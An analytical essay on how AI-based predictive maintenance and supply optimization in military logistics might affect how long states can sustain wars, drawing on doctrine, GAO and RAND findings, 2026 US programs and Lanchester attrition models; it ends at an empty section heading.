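# AI-Optimized Logistics and How Long States Can Sustain Wars

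## What limits how long a state can fight

Military logistics is the work of getting people, weapons, fuel, food and spare parts to where a force needs them, and of keeping its equipment in working order. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, mostly predictive maintenance and supply optimization. Predictive maintenance means repairing or replacing a part when data indicate that it will soon fail, rather than on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Supply optimization means using forecasts and algorithms to decide what to stock, where to hold it and how to move it. A force that does both well should waste less of what it has. Whether this would lengthen or shorten wars is disputed, since states that wear themselves out more slowly may fight for longer, but the side with better supply may win sooner.

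In *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (2019), an essay about fighting in cities, Margarita Konaev expects AI to speed up single engagements because commanders will get intelligence and make decisions faster. She expects the wars themselves to last longer because better protected and supplied soldiers can keep fighting, and because leaders feel less public pressure to stop when fewer soldiers die. Her precedent is the American drone campaign against terrorist groups, which had lasted almost two decades when she wrote. In her account, it kept public support because it seemed cheap and put no American troops at risk. The precedent fits the robot trucks and scout vehicles she discusses, which take soldiers out of danger. Software that predicts engine failures saves lives less directly, so her argument about casualties applies to it only weakly.

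In *The future of military logistics is predictive*, published in Defense One in 2025, Charles Hamilton argues that the force that best anticipates its needs will have a "decisive advantage". Hamilton is a retired lieutenant general who ran US Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the Army's equipment. He contrasts Russian units that ran out of fuel before anyone tried to send more with Ukrainian forces that used data, and Western help, to forecast their needs. He does not claim that better forecasting would shorten wars. It could do so by helping one side win sooner, but a side can also hold an advantage in supply for years without ending the war. Ukraine had been fighting for three years when his article appeared.

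Neither author has measured the effect of AI logistics on a war's length, and neither has anyone else. Konaev remarked in 2019 that few people had even raised the possibility that military AI could prolong wars. A direct test would require wars that resemble each other in everything except the use of AI in logistics, and there are none. Researchers can instead study the steps in between. They can run trials to see whether AI keeps more trucks or aircraft fit for use, use mathematical models to see how a change in losses or supply alters a war of attrition, and check records of past wars to see whether better-supplied states fought longer or shorter ones. The wars in Ukraine and Iran add evidence on what runs short and why. Any answer has to combine this evidence, and the links between the steps are weak, since a state may keep more trucks running but have no shells for them to carry.

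### What runs out

Armed forces use the term sustainment, which is broader than logistics, for everything that keeps a force fighting, including supply, transport, maintenance, repair and medical care. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 4-0, Sustainment* (2026), the purpose of sustainment is to "maintain and prolong operations until mission accomplishment". The U.S. Army's *ADP 4-0, Sustainment* (2019) also includes finance, legal advice, religious support and military bands. NATO adds engineering and contracts with private firms, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Sustainment of Operations*.

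These doctrines all tie sustainment to time. The U.S. Army says sustainment "determines the depth and duration" of operations. But an operation is much smaller than a war. Better supply may let an army keep up an offensive for six weeks instead of three, and the extra three weeks may end the war. So the doctrine is compatible with both Konaev's answer and Hamilton's.

Attrition is the wearing down of people and equipment through continued fighting. How long a side can bear it depends on its stock, the people and equipment it has at a given moment, and its flow, the rate at which new people and equipment arrive. In *Economic Sustainment in Attritional Warfare*, a study of Russia's war economy, Ćorić and Smiljanić (2025) sort a country's weapons into six groups: in use, in reserve, under repair, on the way to the troops, newly built, and received from abroad. Once heavy losses begin, only factories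 and foreign suppliers can add to the total. In their account, repair slows the decline by returning damaged weapons to service, but cannot reverse it.

That limits what AI logistics can do. Better maintenance and faster transport reduce the time weapons spend in repair and in transit, and save some that crews would otherwise abandon, but they don't produce new weapons.

Below that ceiling, the effect on time can still be large. Suppose a hypothetical army starts with 1,000 tanks, permanently loses 100 a month and receives 60 new ones. Its stock falls by 40 a month and runs out after 25 months. If better maintenance and recovery cut permanent losses to 80 a month, the stock falls by 20 a month and lasts 50 months. Cutting losses by a fifth doubles the army's endurance because the gap between losses and replacements was fairly small to begin with, and the cut halves it. At 60 losses a month,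 the stock would never run out. If the enemy's stock also held steady, the war would settle into a stalemate.

However, the sum leaves out the enemy's losses. Tanks that survive keep firing, so the enemy's stock runs down faster. Konaev's answer is based on the tanks lasting longer, while Hamilton's is based on the damage they do to the enemy.

Few states fight until nothing is left. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke 2024) distinguishes military exhaustion, when a side no longer has the forces to fight, from political exhaustion, when a side that could still fight decides the war is not worth continuing. Its example of military exhaustion is the Second World War, by the end of which Germany and Japan had almost no fighting ability left. The United States reached political exhaustion in Vietnam. Its troop numbers there peaked in April 1969, and Congress repealed the resolution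 behind the war in 1970, though the American armed forces remained quite capable of fighting. Vandenbroucke also counts Germany in 1918 as politically exhausted, quoting the British commander Douglas Haig, who judged at the armistice that Germany was "not broken in a military sense". That example is less clear-cut, because the German army had been retreating since August.

Economic exhaustion is the point at which a state can no longer pay for or produce what the war uses up, even if its army is winning. Japan reached this point in 1905. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Treaty of Portsmouth*, Japan had kept the upper hand against Russia throughout their war, but it lacked the money to continue and asked the American president to mediate. The Portsmouth Peace Treaty website's *Russia and Japan, Ready for Peace* adds that Japanese generals pressed for an early end because men and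 materiel had nearly run out and their army had advanced almost as far as Japan could supply it. Both governments struggled to raise foreign loans, and Russia's feared a revolution at home. A state tends to approach several limits at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one stopped it.

Better logistics would ease some of these limits more than others. It acts directly on military exhaustion, since fewer breakdowns and faster repairs keep more weapons in the field. In 1905 it could have helped Japan extend its supply lines, but it would have helped much less with Japan's lenders. Hamilton expects predictive logistics to save billions of dollars, partly because forces could hold smaller stocks in better places, but a large war costs far more than that. Logistics affects political exhaustion mainly through casualties, which are only one of many influences on public opinion, and a government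 that has lost public support may stop fighting while it still has supplies. Ćorić and Smiljanić assume that a war economy fails once its production has fallen short of its losses by a certain total. They keep this threshold fixed for simplicity, but acknowledge that in reality it would shift with morale, inflation, trade and political stability.

### From factory to front

AI can do more at some points on a modern army's long supply route than at others. The American route begins in the industrial base, the public and private plants that make and overhaul weapons. Goods go from there to depots, and then through seaports and airfields to the theater, the region where the fighting takes place. A sustainment command there receives them and sends them forward to units. U.S. Air Force crews repair broken components on site if they can, and send those that need extensive work back to a depot.

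At the factory, a good forecast would let producers start on the right parts and munitions before a shortage appears. Hamilton describes this as a change from "factory to foxhole", where the system pushes large volumes forward whether or not they are the right supplies, to "foxhole to factory", where consumption at the front drives resupply all the way back. But forecasts do not add production lines. Mark Simerly, the general who directs the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies most of the US military's consumable items, said in February 2026 that the United States would rely on the strength of its industrial base to sustain a long fight against an equal opponent. His colleagues described AI as one tool for a surge in supply and added that it depends on strong supply chains.

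Depots must predict what units will request. In a white paper on machine learning, the Defense Logistics Agency concedes that its current planning models rely solely on past demand, which limits their use when a war changes what units consume. Depot supply is the part of the chain best suited to optimization, because the agency has long records and makes similar decisions repeatedly. The agency reports more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use, for tasks such as demand planning and managing supply chain risks.

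Distance also limits how long a state can fight. Hamilton puts American supply lines in the Indo-Pacific at more than 5,000 miles. Software can choose routes and prioritize cargo when space is limited, but most of the physical problem remains. *Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that much of the cargo has to go on large, fairly slow ships through congested and vulnerable choke points. It predicts that AI will improve planning without removing the basic difficulty of sustaining intense fighting across thousands of miles. For supply within the theater, the U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* proposes AI tools in the sustainment commands, training for their staff, and predictive models shared with allies.

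Predictive maintenance mostly helps at the far end of the supply chain, among the units that use the equipment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, explains that software can combine sensor data, such as engine behavior, strain on an airframe and exposure to weather, with repair records and manufacturers' specifications. This helps commanders decide which parts to carry, since their own vehicles can move only so much. A part that arrives before the breakdown keeps a vehicle in action that would otherwise stand idle until the next delivery.

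All of this assumes that supplies reach the front. Interdiction, meaning attacks on the enemy's supplies and transport anywhere along the route, can cancel the gains from good planning even if the attacker does not know how the deliveries were planned.

### Which side gains

The effect on a war also depends on who has the tools. Here, the stronger side is the one that would outlast its enemy if neither had the tools.

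If AI-optimized logistics helps only the stronger side, that side's lead widens, the enemy is exhausted sooner, and the war should get shorter. Hamilton's advantage most naturally leads to an early end in this situation. This situation is plausible in the first years of a new technology, because states with large fleets and long maintenance records have the most data for training AI.

If only the weaker side gains, the same savings postpone its defeat and the war should get longer, unless the gain is big enough to make that side the likely winner. A weaker state does not have to develop the tools itself. According to Hamilton, Ukraine managed its forecasting with Western support, and an ally that already has the software can share it far more easily than it can share tanks.

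The effect of equal logistics gains on both sides is the hardest to predict. Each force wears out more slowly, which suggests a longer war with the same winner, but each also keeps more weapons in action, which speeds up the destruction of both. If the two armies only burn less fuel and stock fewer unneeded parts, both can hold out longer at the same intensity. If they send out more tanks and aircraft every day, losses rise on both sides, and the war could be longer or shorter.

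The United States and China are both putting AI into their military logistics, but they might not benefit equally in a war against each other. *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, warns that the Chinese system needs uninterrupted data links, which an enemy can jam, and that its predictive models draw on stable peacetime data. American systems would face jamming too, at the end of a much longer supply line. A force fighting 5,000 miles from its depots has more waste to eliminate than one fighting near its own coast, but also more to lose when the forecasts fail.

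## How predictive maintenance and supply optimization work, and what trials have measured

*Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for the US Congress, uses a vehicle tire to compare predictive maintenance with older approaches. If a crew waits for the tire to fail at speed, it may also have to repair the suspension, and people may get hurt. Replacing every tire after 30,000 miles or three years wastes some good ones. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and records of earlier tires to choose a better replacement date for each tire.

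### From sensor readings to a repair

Sensors on a helicopter gearbox can record vibration and temperature, and maintenance records show how long similar gearboxes lasted and in what conditions. Software compares the gearbox's readings with those of gearboxes that later failed and estimates how much longer it will last, usually as a probability, such as a 5% chance of failure in the next 20 flight hours. Forces don't always need new sensors or AI for this, because they may already have useful records that they can analyze with simple statistics.

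Someone then has to choose how likely a failure must be before the crew replaces the part. Suppose, hypothetically, that an early replacement costs $10,000 and a failure in flight costs $200,000. In the simplest calculation, early replacement saves money on average once the chance of failure before the next inspection passes 5%, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. The threshold should change in a war. If a unit has one spare gearbox and expects no delivery for a month, an early replacement uses up a part that another helicopter may need more, so the commander may accept a higher risk of failure.

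A low threshold for flagging parts produces false alarms, which waste parts and mechanics' time, while a high threshold misses more failures. Lt. Gen. William Swan, who heads Marine Corps aviation, wants to know when parts will break "to a probability", and in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026) he calls "90% or so" good enough. Whether it is depends on what the 90% measures and how rare failures are. If 10 of 1,000 gearboxes will fail next month, a tool that catches 90% of the failing ones and correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones will flag nine that are about to fail and 99 that are fine. Crews would have to open 108 gearboxes to find nine of the 10 that will fail.

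In the gearbox example, only 8% of alerts would be valid, even though the tool is "90% accurate". GAO mentions an airline that claims more than 95% of its alerts are valid. Inspecting many healthy parts to find a failing one may be worthwhile for a part that keeps a helicopter in the air, but for a truck's alternator, the inspections would probably take more time than the breakdowns. Predictive maintenance also depends on mechanics being willing to act on the alerts, and a mechanic who has opened a dozen healthy gearboxes in a row may stop responding to them.

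### What better maintenance adds to a fleet

Availability is the share of time that a piece of equipment is fit for use:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + downtime)

Downtime covers the whole period out of service, including the wait for a mechanic and for parts. If a vehicle runs for 70 days between failures and each failure causes 30 days of downtime, its availability is 70%. Availability would reach 75% if the time between failures rose to 90 days, or if downtime fell to about 23 days. Predictive maintenance can improve both, because crews can catch small faults before they damage other parts and order replacements while the vehicle is still running. Armed forces usually report a similar measure, the mission-capable rate, which is the share of a fleet that can carry out at least one of its assigned tasks at a given time.

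Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles, with 30% out of service. If better maintenance cut that share to 25%, the army would have 50 more vehicles in the field. If combat destroyed 30 vehicles a month, this one-time gain would cover less than two months of losses. Even maintenance that kept every vehicle in service would add only 300 vehicles, enough to cover ten months of losses.

If enemy fire destroys vehicles in proportion to the number in action, the extra vehicles also raise losses. A force with 750 in the field instead of 700 will lose about 32 a month instead of 30, while doing more damage to the enemy.

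Maintenance has a larger effect when it reduces permanent losses. The hypothetical army with 1,000 tanks doubled its endurance because it permanently lost 80 tanks a month instead of 100. Predictive maintenance reduces these losses mainly by preventing breakdowns where the crew would have to abandon the vehicle. The benefit depends on how many of an army's losses are abandoned vehicles, and it is probably greatest for an army in retreat, which cannot go back to recover them.

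### Deciding what to stock and where to send it

Supply optimization aims to shorten the downtime that crews spend waiting for parts. When a US Air Force unit deploys, for example, it takes a package of spare parts that should last 30 days. Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024), a trade magazine, published a diagram by the research organization RAND of how Air Force software fills the package. The software estimates how many of each part will fail in 30 days, then uses the stock on the shelf to calculate how many requests will go unmet and how many aircraft will stand idle as a result. Finally, it ranks the parts by how much one more of each would raise aircraft availability, so planners can see which to buy first.

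The software forecasts failures by assuming that they follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a unit expects λ failures of a part in 30 days, the chance of exactly k failures is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!. If the average is two, a unit that packs two spares will run short about 32% of the time, and one that packs four will run short about 5% of the time. But the third and fourth spares will go unused on about two deployments out of three, so anyone looking for savings would cut them first.

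The weak point is λ, the expected number of failures. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a RAND study, tested machine-learning models against the Air Force's software on historical data for the A-10C attack aircraft. The existing method predicted failures of many parts poorly, while the machine-learning models predicted them better and were much more cost-effective. However, when the researchers updated the existing method with data, it came quite close to the machine-learning models. The Air Force could therefore get much of the gain by making better use of its records with the old formula.

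The researchers had to extract the records by hand, through scripts and nested menus, and then clean them. They considered AI practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force builds a proper data pipeline. They also advised against using AI to decide which depot should send which part to which base, because splitting the failure records across many bases leaves too few at each for an algorithm to learn from.

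Further up the supply chain, demand planning at the Defense Logistics Agency is about 60% accurate, according to Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio (2026) in *Neglect With the Old, In With the New*. The Army gets 90% of its maintenance parts from the agency, mostly cheap items in large quantities. Until recently the two had incompatible computer systems, so the agency could not see what the Army was consuming. Some parts take two years to arrive, so a shortage caused by a wrong forecast could last longer than a short war.

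The last step is routing. According to the U.S. Army article on AI in the Indo-Pacific, the aim is to combine threat intelligence with terrain and weather data to steer convoys around ambushes and missile zones, and to reroute shipments when a port closes. Ordinary route planning finds the fastest or cheapest path, but in a war the enemy tries to predict that path. A planner may have to choose a slower road on some days to be less predictable, which gives up some of the time or money the software saved.

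### Why peacetime records are a poor guide to war

Wear often causes signs such as gearbox vibration before a part fails, but damage from a mine or drone comes without such warning. Battle damage also affects parts that seldom wear out, such as armor or wiring, so past orders are a poor guide to how many a unit will need. A model trained on peacetime wear can therefore be useless for forecasting how many vehicles will be damaged in combat, even if it can estimate when an engine will fail.

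Combat changes which equipment breaks, even apart from damage by enemy fire. Pyles and Shulman (1995), in *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*, studied American fighters in the 1991 Gulf War and the months of build-up before it. They counted a "break" whenever the crew reported that an aircraft needed repair before its next mission. F-15C fighters in the Gulf immediately began breaking two to three times as often per flight as those at home. F-16Cs at first broke less often than those at home, but more often as combat approached. EF-111A jamming aircraft broke less often than those at home throughout.

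Aircrews were part of the cause. F-15C pilots who expected an enemy attack insisted that every aircraft system work. F-117A crews, who flew much longer missions than in peacetime, demanded more accurate navigation systems. F-111 crews flew too high to need their terrain-following equipment, so demand for parts for it fell. Pyles and Shulman could explain the pattern afterwards, but they argue that planners could not have predicted it and that the next war's pattern will be different.

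Yet the deployed aircraft were fit to fly more of the time than in peacetime. Many units doubled their flights while breaks per flight also doubled, which quadrupled the repair work, but most still reduced their backlog. Pyles and Shulman credit ample people and parts, and improvisation. Depots sent more material than units had asked for, mechanics stripped parts from aircraft that had stayed at home, and a daily cargo flight carried urgent items to Saudi Arabia. The war was short, the enemy could do little to stop the cargo flights, and the Air Force had sent only part of most of its fleets, which left plenty of aircraft to strip.

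Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI "cannot alleviate the scarcity of wartime data", and that it is bad at estimating truly rare events, which may be more common in war. They recommend retraining the models regularly as the fighting goes on. Militaries can also learn from other countries' wars. According to the U.S. Army's *Transforming Sustainment to Deliver Combat Ready Formations*, the war in Ukraine has let the Army try out forecasts of wartime demand for repair parts and ammunition. But the fighting there keeps changing, and Col. Chris Hill, the data chief at Army Materiel Command, estimates in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Say Data is Key to Tackling Contested Logistics* that his analysts have made about five major changes of approach in response.

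Retraining also takes time, because a model needs equipment failures to learn from. Its forecasts will probably be worst in the opening weeks and improve as records from the front come in. If so, AI forecasting would be more useful in the second year of a war than in the first month, and more useful to a side trying to hold out than to one trying to win quickly.

### What the services claimed by 2022

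The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and a firmer instruction in 2007. When GAO reviewed its progress in December 2022, the Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year on weapons maintenance. The services had started pilot projects, but no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts.

Aircraft were ahead of everything else. The Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and to at least 65% of its Chinooks. On the ground, the Marine Corps had begun with 20 trucks. The Navy had tested how a ship's crew responds to predictive alerts on a single destroyer, the USS Mason, and the Air Force was working on a small number of components at a time. GAO collected these results from the services:

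| Equipment | Result that the service reported |
|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in avoided costs over six years; 16% lower spending on parts |
| Chinook helicopters | $24 million in avoided costs; 23% lower spending on parts |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million in avoided costs over six years |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 fewer emergency landings; $100 million in avoided costs over five years |
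| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million in savings over two years |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | After 18 months, 32% less downtime, 69% fewer maintenance hours and 6% higher availability |

The Army also credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. In one case, sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. Preventing accidents reduces permanent losses of aircraft and trained crews, but accidents cause a small share of the losses in a large war.

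Most of the figures measure money, which is hard to convert into months of fighting. The Marine Corps result is the most useful because it includes availability. It also fits the formula. If the time between failures stayed the same, cutting downtime by 32% would raise availability by about 6% for vehicles that had been fit for use about four-fifths of the time. The Marines cut maintenance hours by 69% but downtime by only 32%, which suggests that the vehicles spent much of their downtime waiting for something other than a mechanic's work.

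Nobody could say how much of this was due to prediction, because the services mostly relied on their ordinary maintenance statistics and professional judgment. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits but lacked data showing that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. A unit that receives new sensors may also get more spare parts or more attention from headquarters. To separate these effects, a trial would have to follow similar units without the sensors over the same months.

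The Navy came closest to measuring the effect of predictive maintenance. It tracked the share of its maintenance that was unplanned and, in pilot projects, aimed to reduce that share to 20% for the F/A-18 fighter and 38% for Arleigh Burke destroyers. GAO noted that the Navy still had no repeatable way to evaluate the results.

When GAO last checked, in January 2026, the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations. Each service now has an office in charge of predictive maintenance, and all but the Marine Corps have a full plan for introducing it. Six of the seven open recommendations call for measures of success or regular monitoring of results, and only the Navy has completed both. More than three years after the review, the other three services had not set up the measurements that would show whether predictive maintenance works. The Army has said that it may develop its metrics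 in 2027. The Air Force expected to finish its own by December 2025 but had sent no update.

### The programs of 2026

American military readiness has a lot of room to improve. Schwartz and colleagues cite GAO's finding that 42 of 45 types of military aircraft missed their mission-capable goals in 2024. Swan put the average readiness of Marine Corps aircraft at 62–64% in April 2026.

The Air Force is using prediction to maintain a few older systems. Its engine managers run maintenance software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and plan to add the F100 fighter engine. The service has also been building a forecasting toolkit called PANDA with the software company C3 AI. But DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reports that, according to officials, most of the service's AI work on sustainment was still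 at the stage of experiments or market research. Engineers on the F-16 are testing tools that identify the parts most likely to ground the aircraft. The B-52 bomber should get AI-enabled maintenance within a year, and its decades of records make it a promising candidate, though the colonel in charge of bombers called the work "very difficult to do in practice".

In aviation, the Marine Corps started with supply. In 2022 it began cataloguing repair parts for the F-35 fighter, for which it competes with American allies in a global supply chain. It has since logged every consumable item for the aircraft and used prototype AI tools to assemble two trial packages of parts. Its predictive maintenance tool, the Maintenance Assessment Tool, was due to reach a unit in Yuma, Arizona, in the summer of 2026.

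The Army's largest trial with soldiers, the AI-Assisted Maintenance program (AIAM), helps them look up repair instructions but does not make predictions yet. A soldier types a question on a phone or laptop and gets instructions from the technical manuals, of which the Army has digitized 200 to 250. Soldiers can also record faults and look up spare parts in stock. In early versions, the AI often made up answers, so the developers restricted it to finding and quoting passages in the manuals. About 4,000 users have sent feedback, mostly asking for more equipment or for changes to the procedures. Col. Cory Armstead, one of the officers in charge, described forecasting repairs as "the vision" in DefenseScoop's *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (2026).

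AIAM should shorten downtime without changing the time between failures. If the AI cannot solve a problem, it passes the case to a human expert, who tries to help remotely before anyone travels to the unit. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026), an Army account of a demonstration at a large training exercise in California, reports that mechanics were impressed with the link to the Army's supply system, but it gives no repair times. The developers are adding a feature called Battleshort, which lets a soldier in combat skip the AI and go straight to an expert. This is sensible because step-by-step guidance can be too slow under fire.

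A separate Army project applies the same idea to the infantry squad vehicle, a rugged pickup truck. According to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to aid in vehicle repairs* (2025), engineers were training a language model on about 1,000 hours of video, and the Army's technology chief hoped to run such models on soldiers' smart glasses.

Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Manifest, a "logistics decision engine" from the company Tagup, to plan supply for a whole theater. Planners now search several databases and build spreadsheets by hand, which can take days. Manifest should draw on the same data to produce a set of plans within hours and compare their cost, risk and effect on readiness. A few Marine units already use it at lower levels. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports Tagup's claim that Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25%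 and the amount of material handled by 30% in medical logistics, "with no compromise to readiness". These are the seller's own figures, and they concern the cost of supply. The Marine Corps has not yet reported whether the theater version improves anything.

Larger contracts are following, including a five-year, $115 million agreement for DEFCON AI to build prototypes for Marine Corps logistics. Spending on this scale suggests that the Marine Corps expects large gains, but it isn't evidence that the prototypes will deliver them.

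The tools also can't supply missing parts or mechanics. Schwartz and colleagues trace low readiness to shortages of both, along with old equipment, neglected workshops and poor data. One recent estimate put the Air Force's unfunded need for spare parts at $8.9 billion. Half of its bomber units lack people in key roles, including maintenance. On ten Navy ships in the Indo-Pacific, inspectors found that inventory records were 83–95% accurate, below the required 98%, partly because sailors did not know where the parts were. If a crew learns three weeks early that a pump will fail, the aircraft will still be grounded unless someone can find or make a spare in time, and for many parts three weeks is far too short.

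### Should a force run lean?

Some of the savings come from keeping smaller stocks. Nextgov's *Army Hires AI Firm to Predict When Aircraft, Vehicles & Weapons Will Break* (2019) reports that when the Army hired C3 AI to work on predictive maintenance, officials looked forward to buying spare parts as needed instead of keeping large stockpiles. The Army now uses the term "precision sustainment" for delivering the right quantity to the right place at the right time.

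Mathews (2025), an Army logistics officer, argues in *Precision Sustainment* that precise supply is the wrong approach for units in combat. He sees it as a new name for just-in-time supply, the business practice of holding only what the next round of production requires. That practice saves money by removing slack at every step, so when something goes wrong at one step, the delay spreads to others. He doubts that any tactical unit's supply plan would survive a 30% cut in capacity, and he expects an enemy to inflict cuts of that kind. He would rather duplicate key functions and use several sources of supply, even if that creates some waste. He does support precise supply for the industrial base, where most variables are known.

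His main evidence is the economic collapse during COVID-19, when many American small businesses closed. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, but it is weaker than he allows, because many of those businesses lost customers rather than suppliers. The Gulf War supports him better, because the forecasts were often wrong and large stocks and spare capacity compensated for the errors.

Matt Waller argues in *The Army doesn’t need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture* (2026) that adversaries attack timing and predictability as well as convoys and fuel. A delivery that has to arrive on Tuesday is easier to disrupt than one that can arrive at any time that week.

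Supporters of precise supply reply that surplus supplies are also dangerous. Rob Watts, who works on contested logistics at Army Futures Command, told a meeting covered in AUSA's *Army Seeks Sustainment Precision, Automation* that the Army must stop delivering two or three times what a location requires. Every unneeded load takes up a truck and a driver and exposes both to attack. The U.S. Army's *Surviving the Kill Web* describes supply units as prime targets in Ukraine and recommends that supply units spread out, move more often and use leaner supply chains to survive.

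A hypothetical example illustrates each side's concern. A unit uses 10 tons of supplies a day and carries them in five-ton trucks. With three days of supply, it needs six trucks and runs out three days after the enemy cuts the road. With ten days of supply, it can last through a week-long closure, but it needs 20 trucks, which are harder to hide and fuel. The larger reserve is worth the extra trucks if the enemy is good at cutting roads, but it may not be if the enemy is good at finding and hitting parked trucks.

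Forecasting can ease this trade-off by improving the mix of a load without shrinking it. Hamilton argues in Defense One (2025) for using predictions to choose what goes on the trucks. A unit that leaves behind parts it is unlikely to need has room for more of those it probably will need. Evidence from the Gulf War supports him, since Pyles and Shulman found that extra parts and munitions could not make up for missing ones.

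How much spare stock remains depends on the goal people set for the software. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting their models to overpredict failures of parts that rarely break, which creates a reserve. Someone who wants lower purchasing costs will do the opposite, and commanders have good reason to want lower costs in peacetime, when they have budgets to meet and their supply lines aren't under attack. An army that made that choice would use up its stocks more slowly in a long war, but a few days of successful strikes on its supply line could halt an offensive that an army with more spare stock could have finished.

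## What mathematical models of attrition predict

Estimating how many more months a state could fight with better maintenance or supply requires equations that relate the sizes of two forces to how fast they destroy each other. Most of these equations derive from those the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. He assumed that each soldier or weapon puts a fixed number of enemies out of action per day, so a side's losses depend on how many enemies it faces.

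Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Numbers count for more than quality because a larger force thins out the enemy sooner and takes less fire afterwards. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the example of a red force with twice as many units as a green force whose units are three times as effective. Red's strength is 1 × 2² = 4 and green's is 3 × 1² = 3, so red wins. The law assumes aimed fire, meaning that every shooter picks out a target and a side does not become easier to hit by having more soldiers.

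### Adding reinforcements

Lanchester had single battles in mind. Vandenbroucke applies the same arithmetic to a whole war by adding reinforcements. Two countries, Blue and Red, each start with a stock of weapons and their crews, and each receives new ones at a constant rate:

change in Blue's stock = Blue's reinforcements − r × Red's stock

change in Red's stock = Red's reinforcements − b × Blue's stock

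In the model, each Blue weapon destroys b Red weapons a year and each Red weapon destroys r Blue weapons a year, where b and r are the attrition coefficients. A country is militarily exhausted when its stock of weapons falls to zero, and politically exhausted when its total losses reach a fixed limit.

Stalemates are unstable in these equations. A side that gets slightly ahead destroys a little more than the enemy can replace, and its lead normally grows until the enemy has nothing left.

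Suppose Blue is heading for a military victory. Vandenbroucke proves that more resources for Blue shorten the war and more for Red lengthen it, whether they come as opening stock or as reinforcements. Extra reinforcements for Blue also reduce both sides' losses. Red's losses fall because it loses everything it sends, and a shorter war gives it less time to send more.

Having more resources also delays a country's political exhaustion and hastens its enemy's, whichever side is winning. A government fighting an unpopular war therefore has a reason to send more troops, because a smaller force takes just as many hits and does less to stop them. This holds only if fire is aimed. If extra troops also gave the enemy more targets to hit, sending them could exhaust the public's patience faster.

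### What a 10% gain does

In a hypothetical war, neither side gets reinforcements, both attrition coefficients are 1 per year, and Blue starts with 100 weapons against Red's 80. The war lasts ½ ln[(100 + 80) / (100 − 80)] = 1.10 years, and Blue ends it with 60 weapons.

| Change | Length in years | Blue's losses | Red's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 40 | 80 |
| Blue has 10% more weapons | 0.92 | 34.5 | 80 |
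| Red has 10% more weapons | 1.38 | 52.5 | 88 |
| Both have 10% more weapons | 1.10 | 44 | 88 |
| Both sides' weapons are 10% more active | 1.00 | 40 | 80 |

The gain for Red lengthens the war by more than three months, while the same gain for Blue shortens it by about two. Red's gain has the larger effect because it closes much of the gap between the two sides, and the effect grows as they get closer to parity. If Red had started with 90 weapons, a 10% gain would have lengthened the war from 1.47 years to 2.65.

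The row that applies to AI logistics depends on what the tools do. Abandoning fewer vehicles has the same effect as having a larger stock, while higher availability raises the attrition coefficient. If both sides save weapons equally, the war lasts as long as before, but more weapons are destroyed. If both raise availability equally, the war ends a little sooner. The Marine Corps reported 6% higher availability for its amphibious vehicles, and a gain of that size on both sides would shorten this 13-month war by about three weeks.

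Saving weapons helps more than keeping them running. The war lasts 0.96 years if Blue's weapons alone become 10% more active, compared with 0.92 years if Blue has 10% more weapons.

Faster repair and delivery can also increase the flow of weapons, and equal gains for both sides then lengthen the war. If each side in the example also receives 100 weapons a year, the war lasts 2.29 years. Raising both flows by 10% extends it to 2.38 years, because Blue's lead in opening stock matters less when more of each side's force arrives later. Raising only Blue's flow by 10% shortens the war to 1.97 years, and raising only Red's lengthens it to 2.99.

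### When the stronger side has a casualty limit

The table assumes that Blue will fight to the end. Suppose instead that Blue's government gives up once it has lost 50 weapons and their crews. Blue still wins the original war, in which it loses 40. But if Red starts with 88 weapons instead of 80, Blue reaches its limit after 1.05 years, while Red still has about 16 weapons. Red then wins, and the war is two or three weeks shorter than the original. Better logistics for the weaker side can therefore shorten a war if the stronger side's public will accept only limited losses.

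Vandenbroucke uses this situation to represent a rich democracy fighting a poorer dictatorship whose leaders ignore casualties. To be sure of winning, the democracy needs enough weapons to destroy the enemy before its own losses reach the limit. With a limit of 50, Blue needs 89 weapons to beat Red's 80, 106 to beat 90, and 125 to beat 100. Each additional ten Red weapons require a larger increase in Blue weapons than the previous ten. Without a limit, Blue would only have to stay slightly ahead of Red, and the required increase would be the same each time.

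Vandenbroucke compares this to an arms race that grows increasingly expensive for the democracy. The same holds for logistics. If maintenance saves Red the equivalent of eight weapons on a stock of 80, a 10% gain, Blue needs about 15% more weapons to stay safe.

### How well the model fits the Pacific War

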